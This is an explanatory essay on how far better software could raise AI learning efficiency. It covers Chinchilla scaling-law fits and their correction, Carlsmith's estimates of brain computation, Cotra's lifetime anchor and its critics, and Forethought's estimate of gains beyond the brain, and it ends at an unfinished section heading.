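# Limits on learning efficiency drawn from the human brain and from ideal learners

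## What a limit on learning efficiency means

Learning efficiency measures how much a learner achieves with the data and computation it uses. People and AI systems both learn from data by computing, and researchers have proposed several limits on how efficient this learning can become. Most of these proposals relate to a practical question: how much further could better software take AI if computer chips stopped improving today and nobody built more of them? Software here includes the training algorithm, the design of the model, and the choice and preparation of the data. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates about 12 orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so on that estimate software could make a fixed stock of chips as useful as a trillion times as many. Other arguments lead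 to much smaller numbers or none, partly because "limit" means different things in different arguments.

### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, the network processes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable.

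The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A loss of 2 nats roughly matches the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

Researchers measure the computation in a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. A run with N parameters and D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

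Better software reduces the FLOP needed for a given ability. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, defines effective compute as physical training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If this year's methods need a thousandth of the computation that methods needed at some reference date, the same chips supply three OOMs more effective compute than they did then. Software headroom is the factor by which better algorithms and data could still raise effective compute on fixed hardware.

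### Saving data and saving computation

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, and compute efficiency is how little computation it needs. The two often improve together, but a method can also improve one while worsening the other. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that which trade makes sense depends on which resource is scarce.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) deliberately made this trade, limiting themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but using as much computation as they liked. The usual recipe is to repeat the text and enlarge the model. Beyond a certain number of repeats or parameters, however, the loss on new text began to rise, most likely because the models were memorising the training text. They fixed this by increasing weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero,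 to as much as thirty times its customary strength. They then trained several models independently on the same text and averaged their predictions. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each reached a loss for which the usual recipe would have needed 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size raised that figure to 5.17 times.

The training used a lot of compute. A common rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, would match 200 million tokens with a model of 10 million parameters. The five models together have 7 billion parameters, so every pass over the text takes about 700 times as much compute, and they made many passes. Some of the compute needed to run the models afterwards is avoidable, since a single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text from an ensemble of eight models of that size kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

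Repeated passes over the same data also bring diminishing returns. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) made 256 passes in total over 100 million tokens and matched the loss that a reference series of models reached on about 1.2 billion tokens. With 960 passes, it matched the loss reached on about 1.3 billion, so nearly four times as many passes had the same effect as about 8% more data. Both experiments are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used to train large models, and we can only extrapolate whether the savings hold at that scale. But they do show that a learner can use data efficiently while using computation inefficiently, so a limit on one need not limit the other.

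### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of a model's parameters and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is again the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of parameters or data removes; Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. A/N^a is the penalty for a finite model, since even a perfectly trained network of N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^b is the penalty for training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink.

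The published constants contained an error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a figure, fitted the formula again and obtained different values. Two faults explained most of the discrepancy. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the lead authors later confirmed, and the original paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which distorted the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fitted the formula to models trained on another collection of web text, C4, with the two exponents held equal.

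| Fit | E (nats) | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, C4 text | 1.87 | 521 | 0.353 | 1,488 | 0.353 |

The corrections change the recommended ratio of training data to model size. At Chinchilla's scale, the recommended ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter with the original constants, although Chinchilla itself had 20. With the re-fit it is about 20, which agrees with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. (Developers now often go far beyond 20 on purpose because a small model with long training is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.) The corrections also change how close existing models seem to be to the floor, E. For Chinchilla's size and data, the formula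 gives a loss 0.23 nats above E with the original unrounded constants, but only 0.16 above with the re-fit. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for E and of 1,293 for B, so even the corrected numbers are imprecise.

The re-fit also shows that adding compute alone reduces loss slowly. If compute is divided optimally between parameters and data, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss (everything above E), and halving that loss takes about fifty times the compute. A better method could improve on this by lowering A or B. Halving B, for example, would cut the data needed for the same data penalty by a factor of about 6.6. A better method could also raise an exponent, as Hoffmann and colleagues urge future work to do, and its advantage would then grow with scale.

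The fitted constants describe one way of training on one kind of text, so it would be a mistake to read them as limits on learning. When Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay for each model size, the exponent for parameters was 1.02, about three times the value that Hoffmann and colleagues found, though Kim and colleagues trained on a small, repeated body of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to diffusion models, which generate text by a different procedure, and found that their best allocation uses 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's. The formula also doesn't extrapolate especially well. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), a version fitted only to smaller runs predicted losses poorly on test runs that used up to fifty times more compute. The curve summarizes what current methods do and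 gives no reason to think that nobody will find a better one.

### Existence proofs and impossibility results

Claims about the limits of learning rest on two kinds of evidence. An existence proof is a system that already learns with a certain amount of data or computation. If the brain reaches human ability with that amount, then such learning is possible, and software can improve at least that far. An impossibility result shows that no learner of a stated class can do better than a certain level, which sets a maximum on how far software in that class can improve.

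The brain and theorems about the computation a task needs are both said to give "bounds", which can be confusing because whether a bound is upper or lower depends on what is being measured. The brain gives an upper bound on the computation that human-level learning requires, and therefore a lower bound on software headroom, the amount by which better software could reduce the computation used. A theorem that a task needs at least a certain amount of computation gives a lower bound on the computation required and an upper bound on headroom. It is a mistake to treat the brain as a ceiling on efficiency, because nothing about the brain shows that a learner could not use less computation.

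Forethought's estimate illustrates this distinction. It compares lifetime training compute, the computation that a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, with a projected AI training run. It puts the first at 1e24 FLOP and the second at 1e29, a gap of "at least" 5 OOMs if a FLOP is about as useful in the machine as in the brain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that better data and better algorithms than the brain's would add another 4 to 10 OOMs, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. The human brain is an existence proof for the first 5 OOMs. The rest are a judgement about systems that nobody has built yet, which could be right but has less evidence to support it.

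Impossibility results hold only under certain conditions. The Bayes-optimal learner, a standard of comparison, weighs every hypothesis by the data and by its prior (what it assumes about the world before it sees the data) and has no limit on computation. If the prior describes the world correctly, no learner can predict better on average, so this ideal sets a lower limit on how much data a learner needs. It doesn't show whether a physical machine could carry out the calculation. Text has a different kind of limit in its entropy rate, the average uncertainty per symbol that remains for a perfect predictor who has seen all the preceding text. Other theorems concern computation, and many of them apply to the statistical query learner, which receives only noisy averages over the data and is a standard model of gradient descent, the parameter-by-parameter adjustment that trains neural networks.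 A learner that inspects individual examples is outside that class and may not be subject to these theorems.

An existence proof such as the human brain shows that a system with certain advantages can learn with a certain efficiency, but an engineer can match that efficiency only by supplying the same advantages or substitutes for them. The brain starts with a structure that evolution shaped, and it learns through a body and among other people. If those advantages account for much of its efficiency, the brain still proves that efficient learning is possible, but it is a weaker guide to what a better training algorithm could do by itself.

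### Room downwards and room upwards

Headroom can mean the same ability for less compute, or more ability for the same compute. DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla illustrate both. Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, too few for a model of that size to make the best use of its compute. Using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, Gopher's loss should be about 2.00 nats. A run with a better balance of parameters and tokens could reach that loss with about half of Gopher's compute, or use all of it and reach about 1.98. That difference is small, but the lowest possible loss under these constants is 1.82, and Chinchilla, with similar compute, clearly outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tests.

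An innovation can let models reach existing abilities with less compute (room downwards) without helping them reach higher ones (room upwards). Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is the clearest example. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, the language model BERT, for about 3% of the original training compute, but the method requires a teacher that already has the ability. Other innovations help more as compute budgets grow. In experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16 FLOP. In the simplest picture, which Epoch AI draws as a graph of ability against compute, an innovation shifts the whole curve to the left by a fixed factor, so one number measures room in both directions. When the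 gain changes with scale, as the transformer's did, a multiplier describes it only at a stated scale.

The human brain shows that human-level ability can be learned with roughly the resources a brain uses in a lifetime. This is evidence about how far the resources needed to reach that level could fall. To conclude that a training run five orders of magnitude larger could reach abilities far above the human level, one has to assume that the efficient method would keep producing gains at scales where no brain has ever operated. That assumption may well hold, but it needs a separate argument.

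### The main positions

Forethought, with Davidson and Houlden, holds that software could go well beyond what the brain achieves. A more cautious view in Epoch AI's newsletter is that software has been improving several-fold a year, but that much of the gain probably depends on better data and larger training runs. Some researchers think that people need less data chiefly because they do more computation on each piece of it. Others credit evolution, or the way children explore and learn from those around them. Researchers who follow Ray Solomonoff, who described an ideal predictor in 1964, measure learners against the least data that any learner could need. Those who follow Claude Shannon, who estimated the entropy of printed English in 1951, measure them against the uncertainty in language itself. Complexity theorists look for problems on which computation remains the obstacle however much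 data there is.

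## The human brain as proof that cheaper learning is possible

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and within a few decades of birth it can do advanced mathematics or AI research. If it learns to do this with far less computation than developers use to train AI systems, it shows that AI software has room to improve. The argument requires an estimate of how much computation a brain performs and a comparison in which the brain and the machine have learned to do the same work. It doesn't require a theory of how the brain learns or the extrapolation of a trend.

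### From synapses to 1e24 FLOP

The usual figure for a human's lifetime training compute, 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), is the brain's computing rate multiplied by about 30 years. Thirty years is 9.5e8 seconds, which rounds to 1e9. Counting only the first 18 years would lower the result by only 40%, so nearly all of the uncertainty is in the rate.

The rate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 study *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith is a philosopher by training and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do.

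Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts signals between neurons. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. The brain has roughly 1e11 neurons and 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. One FLOP can represent the simplest effect of each arriving spike on the receiving neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated. This gives a total of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second. Modelling whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron, which for 1e11 neurons comes to the same range.

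The changes by which a brain learns also have to fit into this budget. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer study, says they plausibly do, partly because of the timescales on which they happen, but calls them a significant source of uncertainty. That uncertainty matters more for the lifetime figure than for his own question, because a computer could imitate an adult brain for an hour without learning much, while a simulated childhood consists largely of learning.

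Carlsmith checks the range against methods that start from a part of the brain whose function computers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does about 1e9 calculations per second: 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement, ten times a second, for each of a million nerve cells that send signals to the brain. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass or synapses, which gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second. But the retina does more than detect edges and movement, and recent neural networks that predict the firing of its cells imply 1e16 to 1e20 for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats these higher numbers as weak evidence, since the networks may be much larger than necessary. A similar calculation scales up from an image classifier to the visual cortex and then to the whole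 brain, and gives 1e13 to 3e17, though Carlsmith describes some of its inputs as "very made-up".

Landauer's principle provides a looser check. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3e-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. This limits the FLOP needed to match the brain only if matching it takes no more than one FLOP per erased bit. Carlsmith thinks this is the case, mainly because the brain's parts use far more than the minimum energy. A single spike in the cortex dissipates more than ten billion times the energy needed to erase one bit.

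Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. Over 1e9 seconds, the central value of 1e15 comes to 1e24 FLOP, and the range of 1e13 to 1e17 comes to 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP.

Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough for a new one, though a better design might need fewer.

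Counting components can also give a badly wrong estimate. A V100 graphics chip has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and allowed one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate 2e19 FLOP per second, but the chip performs about 1e14. If synapses are as poor a guide to the brain's useful work as transistors are to the chip's, the lifetime figure is too high by a factor of 200,000. Carlsmith warns that the same lack of understanding could also make an estimate too low. Biologists have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet when he wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

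### Cotra's lifetime anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his figures to forecast when companies would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with world-changing effects. Her draft report uses "biological anchors", quantities in nature that might indicate how much computation the training needs, such as the computation in all of animal evolution. Her lifetime anchor multiplies the 1e24 FLOP by a penalty for computers being less efficient than brains. She gave the penalty a probability distribution centred on 1,000, so the anchor is centred on 1e27 FLOP.

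Cotra had two main reasons for the penalty. Neural networks seemed to need much more data than people do. Human products also tend to be less energy-efficient than their biological counterparts, by roughly 1 to 3 OOMs to run and 3 to 5 OOMs to make. The two ranges meet at her penalty of 3 OOMs. Even so, she gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast, because if 1e24 FLOP were enough, somebody could have trained transformative AI years earlier. A run of that size would have cost about $10 million in 2019, and DeepMind had already used about 1e23 FLOP on AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II.

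Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning algorithms, rejects the penalty because he thinks it counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already converted neurons and synapses into FLOP on a computer. Byrnes compares this to estimating electricity use. At 5e9 FLOP per joule, a computer performing 1e15 FLOP per second draws 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times as much as a brain. Nobody would then multiply that figure by another 1,000, to 200 megawatts, on the ground that human products are generally less efficient than living things. Byrnes also argues that a machine running the brain's own learning algorithm should need about as much data as a brain.

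Scott Alexander passed on a related objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, in *Open Thread 422* (2026) on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra had estimated that machines were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, which may not be the same quantity as the factor of 1,000. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that this estimate drew on comparisons of kidneys with dialysis machines and of leaves with solar panels, and on the energy efficiency of a V100 GPU. Most of these comparisons would have come out about the same in 2000 or 2040, so they contain little information about the learning algorithms of 2020.

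Cotra and Byrnes are partly answering different questions. Cotra asked how much computation training would take with the methods that developers had or would soon have, while Byrnes asks how much it would take with the brain's method, once somebody understands it. If the penalty does measure how much worse current algorithms learn, better software could remove it, and the factor of 1,000 is an estimate of how much more efficient learning could become.

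Cotra's forecast put the arrival of transformative AI around the 2050s, which by 2026 looked too late to many people who follow the subject. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that most of her model held up and that one input caused most of the error. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the later figures he uses show a 200% improvement, a tripling. Cotra had said that she had studied this part least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. That corresponds to an improvement of about 68% a year, which Cotra reduced because progress on a narrow benchmark might be faster than progress towards transformative AI.

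According to Alexander, who draws on an assessment by John Crox, the forecasts implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that error compounds to a factor of about 230. When Crox put the newer numbers into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the predicted date moved to 2030.

A critic of this defence replied in *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* that the hard part was estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Alexander thinks the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the forecast barely changes if you keep only the most plausible one, a human brain planning over hours or days.

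Neither side's argument shows whether 1e24 is right, because a forecast can get the date roughly right with the wrong compute requirement. However, a rough calculation with Alexander's figures casts doubt on the lifetime anchor as a forecast. The largest published estimate for a training run is about 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for five years, that run would be equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, more than 100 times the centre of Cotra's lifetime anchor. Yet in 2026 Alexander still wrote of human-level AI as something nobody had built. Either the penalty of 1,000 was too small for the methods developers use, or those methods have improved less at general learning than the tripling suggests. Neither explanation would weaken the existence proof, because nobody has trained a machine by the brain's method.

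### The gap to actual and projected training runs

Chinchilla's training used 5.9e23 FLOP, roughly 60% of the central estimate for the brain's computation over a human lifetime. The model could answer many questions, but it could not do the job of an adult professional, so the brain achieved far more with similar compute. Grok 4 is a more demanding comparison because it is much more capable, but its training used an estimated 500 human lifetimes of compute, about 2.7 OOMs more than one lifetime. The table shows how strongly this gap depends on the estimate of brain computation. Its last column uses a projected training run of 1e28 FLOP.

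| Brain computation (FLOP per second) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | Grok 4, 5e26 FLOP, in lifetimes | Projected run, 1e28 FLOP, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13, low end of Carlsmith's range | 1e22 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1e15, central value | 1e24 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 1e17, high end of the range | 1e26 | 5 | 100 |
| 1e21, more than he thinks necessary | 1e30 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

The lifetime total equals Grok 4's compute if the brain performs the equivalent of 5e17 FLOP per second. Above that rate, the brain would no longer be evidence that learning can take less compute than Grok 4 used. Carlsmith's preferred range stays below that rate, but the estimates from networks that predict retinal firing extend well above it. Another estimate, 1e21 FLOP per second, is also well above it. That estimate comes from a large neural network that other researchers trained to imitate one detailed model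 of a neuron. Carlsmith gives it little weight by itself because smaller networks might be good enough.

One of Forethought's two comparisons with future systems, in its March 2025 note, gives a gap of 5 OOMs. It relies on a projection that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 1e29 FLOP, which assumes that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026, but the 1e29 figure is still a projection from 18 months earlier, and it looks high. It is 200 times the estimate for Grok 4, an increase that would take about four years at the growth in physical compute that Alexander reports, 3.6-fold a year. A model on that trend in September 2026 would have used about 2e27 FLOP, which would make the gap a little over 3 OOMs.

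The later comparison concerns ASARA, Forethought's term for AI systems that can fully automate AI research and development. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) defines it as AI that can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Davidson and Houlden suppose, in what they call a "very toy calculation", that developers train ASARA with 1e28 FLOP. That is 4 OOMs more than 1e24, a gap they widen to between 2 and 6 OOMs because both numbers are uncertain.

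The range of 2 to 6 OOMs leaves no allowance for error in ASARA's training compute, because Carlsmith's range for brain computation, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, produces all of it with training compute fixed at 1e28 FLOP. If 1e27 FLOP proves enough, the gap shrinks by one OOM at every estimate of brain computation. Forethought measures the room for improvement that will remain when ASARA arrives, and any software improvement before then will use up some of the room that exists today.

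### Byrnes's lower estimate

Byrnes thinks the brain's lifetime total of computation is probably more than a machine needs. In his 2021 argument, he assumed four things for the sake of argument: human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm; that algorithm differs fundamentally from those of deep neural networks; people could understand it, though nobody does yet; and researchers will eventually discover it. Given these assumptions, he found it plausible that training from scratch would cost less than $10 million.

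Byrnes's main reason is that running an algorithm takes much less computation than simulating the hardware that runs it. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer if it did so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes also gives a biological example. Some circuits of neurons only produce a regular rhythm, and one might consist of 30 neurons that pass a wave of activity around a loop. Carlsmith's method counts computation for every spike at every synapse in the loop, whereas a programmer who knew the circuit's purpose could write a single line of code that computes a sine wave.

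Computers also have a speed advantage over brains, which Byrnes puts at about 7 orders of magnitude. A fast serial processor can imitate a slow parallel one, but not the reverse. He therefore expects the right multiplier on the brain's figure to be well below 1, at least after engineers have spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

Byrnes has also made the stronger claim that about one consumer graphics card would be enough to train human-level AI. Such a card performs around 1e14 FLOP per second, so it would need about 300 years to perform 1e24 FLOP, the central estimate for lifetime learning. To finish within a year, the algorithm would have to use about 1/300 as much compute. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, training would take about three years. If counting synapses overstates the brain's useful computation by the same factor as counting transistors overstates a V100's,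 the card would finish in 14 hours.

The speed at which information moves around the brain gives some support to a low estimate of the brain's computation. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that a V100 GPU moves information 10 times as fast as the brain over short distances and 300 times as fast over long ones. If evolution balanced communication and computation sensibly, the brain may perform no more computation than the V100, about 1e14 FLOP per second. Carlsmith reports this argument but did not check the estimates.

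Memory is a problem for the claim. If each synapse stores about one byte, holding 1e14 to 1e15 synapses takes 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, however little arithmetic they do. Training on one card therefore requires an algorithm that computes less and also stores far less than the brain appears to store. Byrnes's reasoning about simulation could apply here too, since a programmer who replaces 30 neurons with a formula no longer needs their synapses. But nobody has found an algorithm compact enough for one card, and the brain doesn't show that one exists, only that the brain's own compute and memory are enough.

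### Whether equal computation does equal work

Brains don't perform floating-point operations. The 1e24 is an estimate of how many a computer would need to imitate one, so we can't simply divide one count by the other as if brains and chips performed the same kind of operation. Carlsmith doubts that the brain has a single well-defined equivalent in FLOP, and he returns to his bridge to explain the difficulty. If the old bridge is made of steel, you can ask how many bricks would be enough to build another one, but there is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel is "equivalent" to.

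Those FLOP might also take more time and money than the same number in an ordinary training run. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory, and can move data quickly enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy. Developers design neural networks around the large, regular matrix multiplications that chips do well, whereas a simulated brain would send scattered signals across an enormous network. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he had nowhere to store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so the program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. A learner that needs 500 times fewer FLOP than Grok 4 but leaves the chips idle most of the time would save much less than a factor of 500 in money or hours.

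The other condition is Forethought's assumption that ASARA, when it runs, matches a human expert per unit of compute. Suppose a training run of 1e28 FLOP yields a system that does an expert's work at 1e15 FLOP per second, the central estimate for a brain. The machine and the human are then equivalent workers, but the machine used 10,000 times as much compute to learn. If the system instead does the same work at 1e13 FLOP per second, the same chips can run 100 times as many workers. Part of the extra training compute went toward that advantage, as it does when developers train a small model for longer than the scaling law recommends, so the gap of 4 OOMs overstates how inefficiently the machine learned. If the system needs 1e17 FLOP per second, it takes more compute than a human both to train and to run, and the gap understates the inefficiency.

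This condition is far from guaranteed. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, Chinchilla uses about 1.4e12 FLOP per second when it generates ten tokens a second, some 700 times less than the central estimate for a brain. Chinchilla and a person took about the same amount of compute to train, but the brain used it to run a much larger system on much less data. Some of the person's advantage may therefore come from having a larger brain, and a developer who wanted the same result would need the extra compute for a larger system every time it ran.

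People and language models also learn different things, so the ratio of their training compute is not a clean measure of learning efficiency. One human lifetime of computation produces one person, who may know a single profession and a language or two. A large language model learns something about almost every profession and dozens of languages in a single training run, and developers can then copy it as often as they like. But a teenager can learn to drive a car or run a household, and 1e24 FLOP of language-model training provides neither skill.

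## The case that learning can go far beyond the brain

The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but it is unlikely to be the most efficient learner possible. Evolution had to build brains out of living cells, and people learn from whatever they happen to experience. In an August 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how much these constraints reduce efficiency. They list seven ways an engineered learner could improve on a human one, give a range for each, and conclude that learning could become 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than it is over a human lifetime.

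### The seven factors

| Factor | Estimated gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000x | A person has about 1e14 synapses but takes in only about 1e9 data points in 30 years |
| Irrelevant experience | 3 to 10x | An expert spends at most eight hours a day learning things that matter for the job |
| Data quality | 3 to 300x | Even relevant material is far from the best that a good teacher could prepare |
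| Physical constraints on neurons | 3 to 100x | Signals travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts only to what happens near it |
| Variation between people | 3 to 10x | Combining the best existing mutations could produce a much more capable brain |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30x | Evolution searches blindly and often misses the best solution |
| Coordination | 3 to 10x | People share what they know through language, which is slow and imperfect |

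The range for irrelevant experience comes partly from counting hours. A machine could study its subject 24 hours a day, while a person manages eight at most, which gives the factor of 3. A factor of 10 would mean the person spends only 2.4 hours a day on relevant study, which is plausible for someone who also reads poetry and history. But hours that look irrelevant may still be useful. A future AI researcher learns to read, argue and plan long before studying neural networks, and it isn't clear how much of that a machine could skip.

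On data quality, Davidson and Houlden point out that people learn much faster when an outstanding communicator has put effort into organising the material. AI systems could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of performance well above the human level. Like distillation, these demonstrations need a teacher that already has the ability. They could make a superhuman skill easy to copy, but the first system to acquire it would have to learn it some other way. Preparing the material may also take a lot of compute, as Forethought acknowledges, which would have to come from the same fixed stock of chips.

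Physical constraints limit how the brain can learn. Signals travel slowly between its parts, which rules out some designs. The brain also can't use weight sharing, in which a network applies the same parameters in many places, as a transformer does at every position in a text. And a synapse changes according to activity in its neighbourhood, whereas gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to its effect on the final error, however far away that error appears. But Davidson and Houlden also mention that chips have their own constraints, particularly on memory access, and that evolution developed the brain's hardware and learning algorithm together, while better software has to run on chips that already exist.

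The upper figure for variation between people rests on a rough rule that each doubling of the computation in a lifetime of learning corresponds to about 30 IQ points. By that rule, a gain of 100 IQ points takes 3.3 doublings, or 10 times the computation. Nobody can test the rule at that level, because an IQ 100 points above the average is more than six standard deviations above it.

Evolution can produce clumsy designs, so better learning algorithms than the brain's may exist. In giraffes, for example, one nerve runs down the neck and back up again, ending close to where it began. The human genome also limits how complicated the brain's learning algorithm can be, since it holds no more than about 1e9 bits. AI systems could write far longer algorithms, or put knowledge into a machine directly so that the machine doesn't have to learn it. But a longer algorithm isn't necessarily better, and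 it's hard to tell from this argument how large the gain would be.

AI systems might coordinate by exchanging the numbers inside their networks directly instead of putting thoughts into words, which could let large teams of them achieve more. But coordination would mostly increase what a team accomplishes after its members are trained. The other six factors concern how much one learner gets out of its training, so multiplying all seven together mixes two quantities.

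### From seven ranges to 6 to 16 OOMs

Multiplying the seven lower figures gives about 7,300, a little under 4 OOMs, and multiplying the upper ones gives 9e13, almost 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the upper estimate to 10 OOMs.

Some of these factors clearly overlap. Irrelevant material is one kind of poor-quality data, and mutations that make some people more intelligent probably work in part by improving the brain's learning algorithm. But dropping irrelevant experience and variation between people only lowers the top of the range from 14 to 12 OOMs. Forethought lowers it to 10 and gives no calculation that produces that figure. The other 2 OOMs come from further overlap or from a feeling that the number was too big.

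Multiplying all the extremes together also treats the seven estimates as if they were all wrong in the same direction. Suppose instead that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve when measured in OOMs. The product then has a 90% chance of lying between about 6.5 and 11.4 OOMs. On those assumptions, the published range of 4 to 10 is too low at both ends. The errors are probably not independent, since someone who is optimistic about one kind of improvement tends to be optimistic about the others, but the calculation shows how much the total depends on how one combines the estimates.

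Davidson and Houlden expect ASARA's training to be 2 to 6 OOMs less efficient than a human lifetime of learning. They add this gap to the 4 to 10 OOMs of possible improvement beyond the brain, which gives AI 6 to 16 OOMs of room to improve, with a midpoint of 11. Forethought's earlier estimate of about 12 OOMs, from March 2025, combines the same 4 to 10 OOMs with a single figure of 5 for the gap up to the brain. The two totals are close because they share their most uncertain part, so neither confirms the other. If the gap up to the brain is nearer 3 OOMs, as the trend in training compute suggests for a model released in late 2026, the March estimate falls to about 10.

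The March note also estimates how far computer chips could improve. This estimate starts from a law of physics, so it has a firmer basis than the 4 to 10 OOMs for software beyond the brain, which aren't based on any physical constant. Landauer's principle allows about 3e20 bit erasures per joule. If each FLOP erases about ten bits, a conventional chip can't do better than 3e19 FLOP per joule. Chips in 2025 reached about 1e13, which leaves roughly 6.5 OOMs. The number of erasures per FLOP is a guess, and reversible computing might get around the limit.

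Davidson and Houlden's total describes how much ability could improve with the same training compute. It soon gives absurd results if it is used to estimate how far compute could fall for the same ability. Ten OOMs below the brain's 1e24 FLOP is 1e14 FLOP, which a consumer graphics card can perform in about a second and which is enough for Chinchilla to generate about 700 tokens. Davidson and Houlden accept that the possible reduction in compute could be much smaller than their total, because nobody could train a human-level system with the compute that GPT-4 uses in a single forward pass.

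The upward reading avoids this problem but is harder to picture. It means that a better learner could get as much from one lifetime of computation as the brain's method would get from ten billion lifetimes, and it's unclear what a brain ten billion times as large or as long-lived could do.

### Does the brain have too little data for its size?

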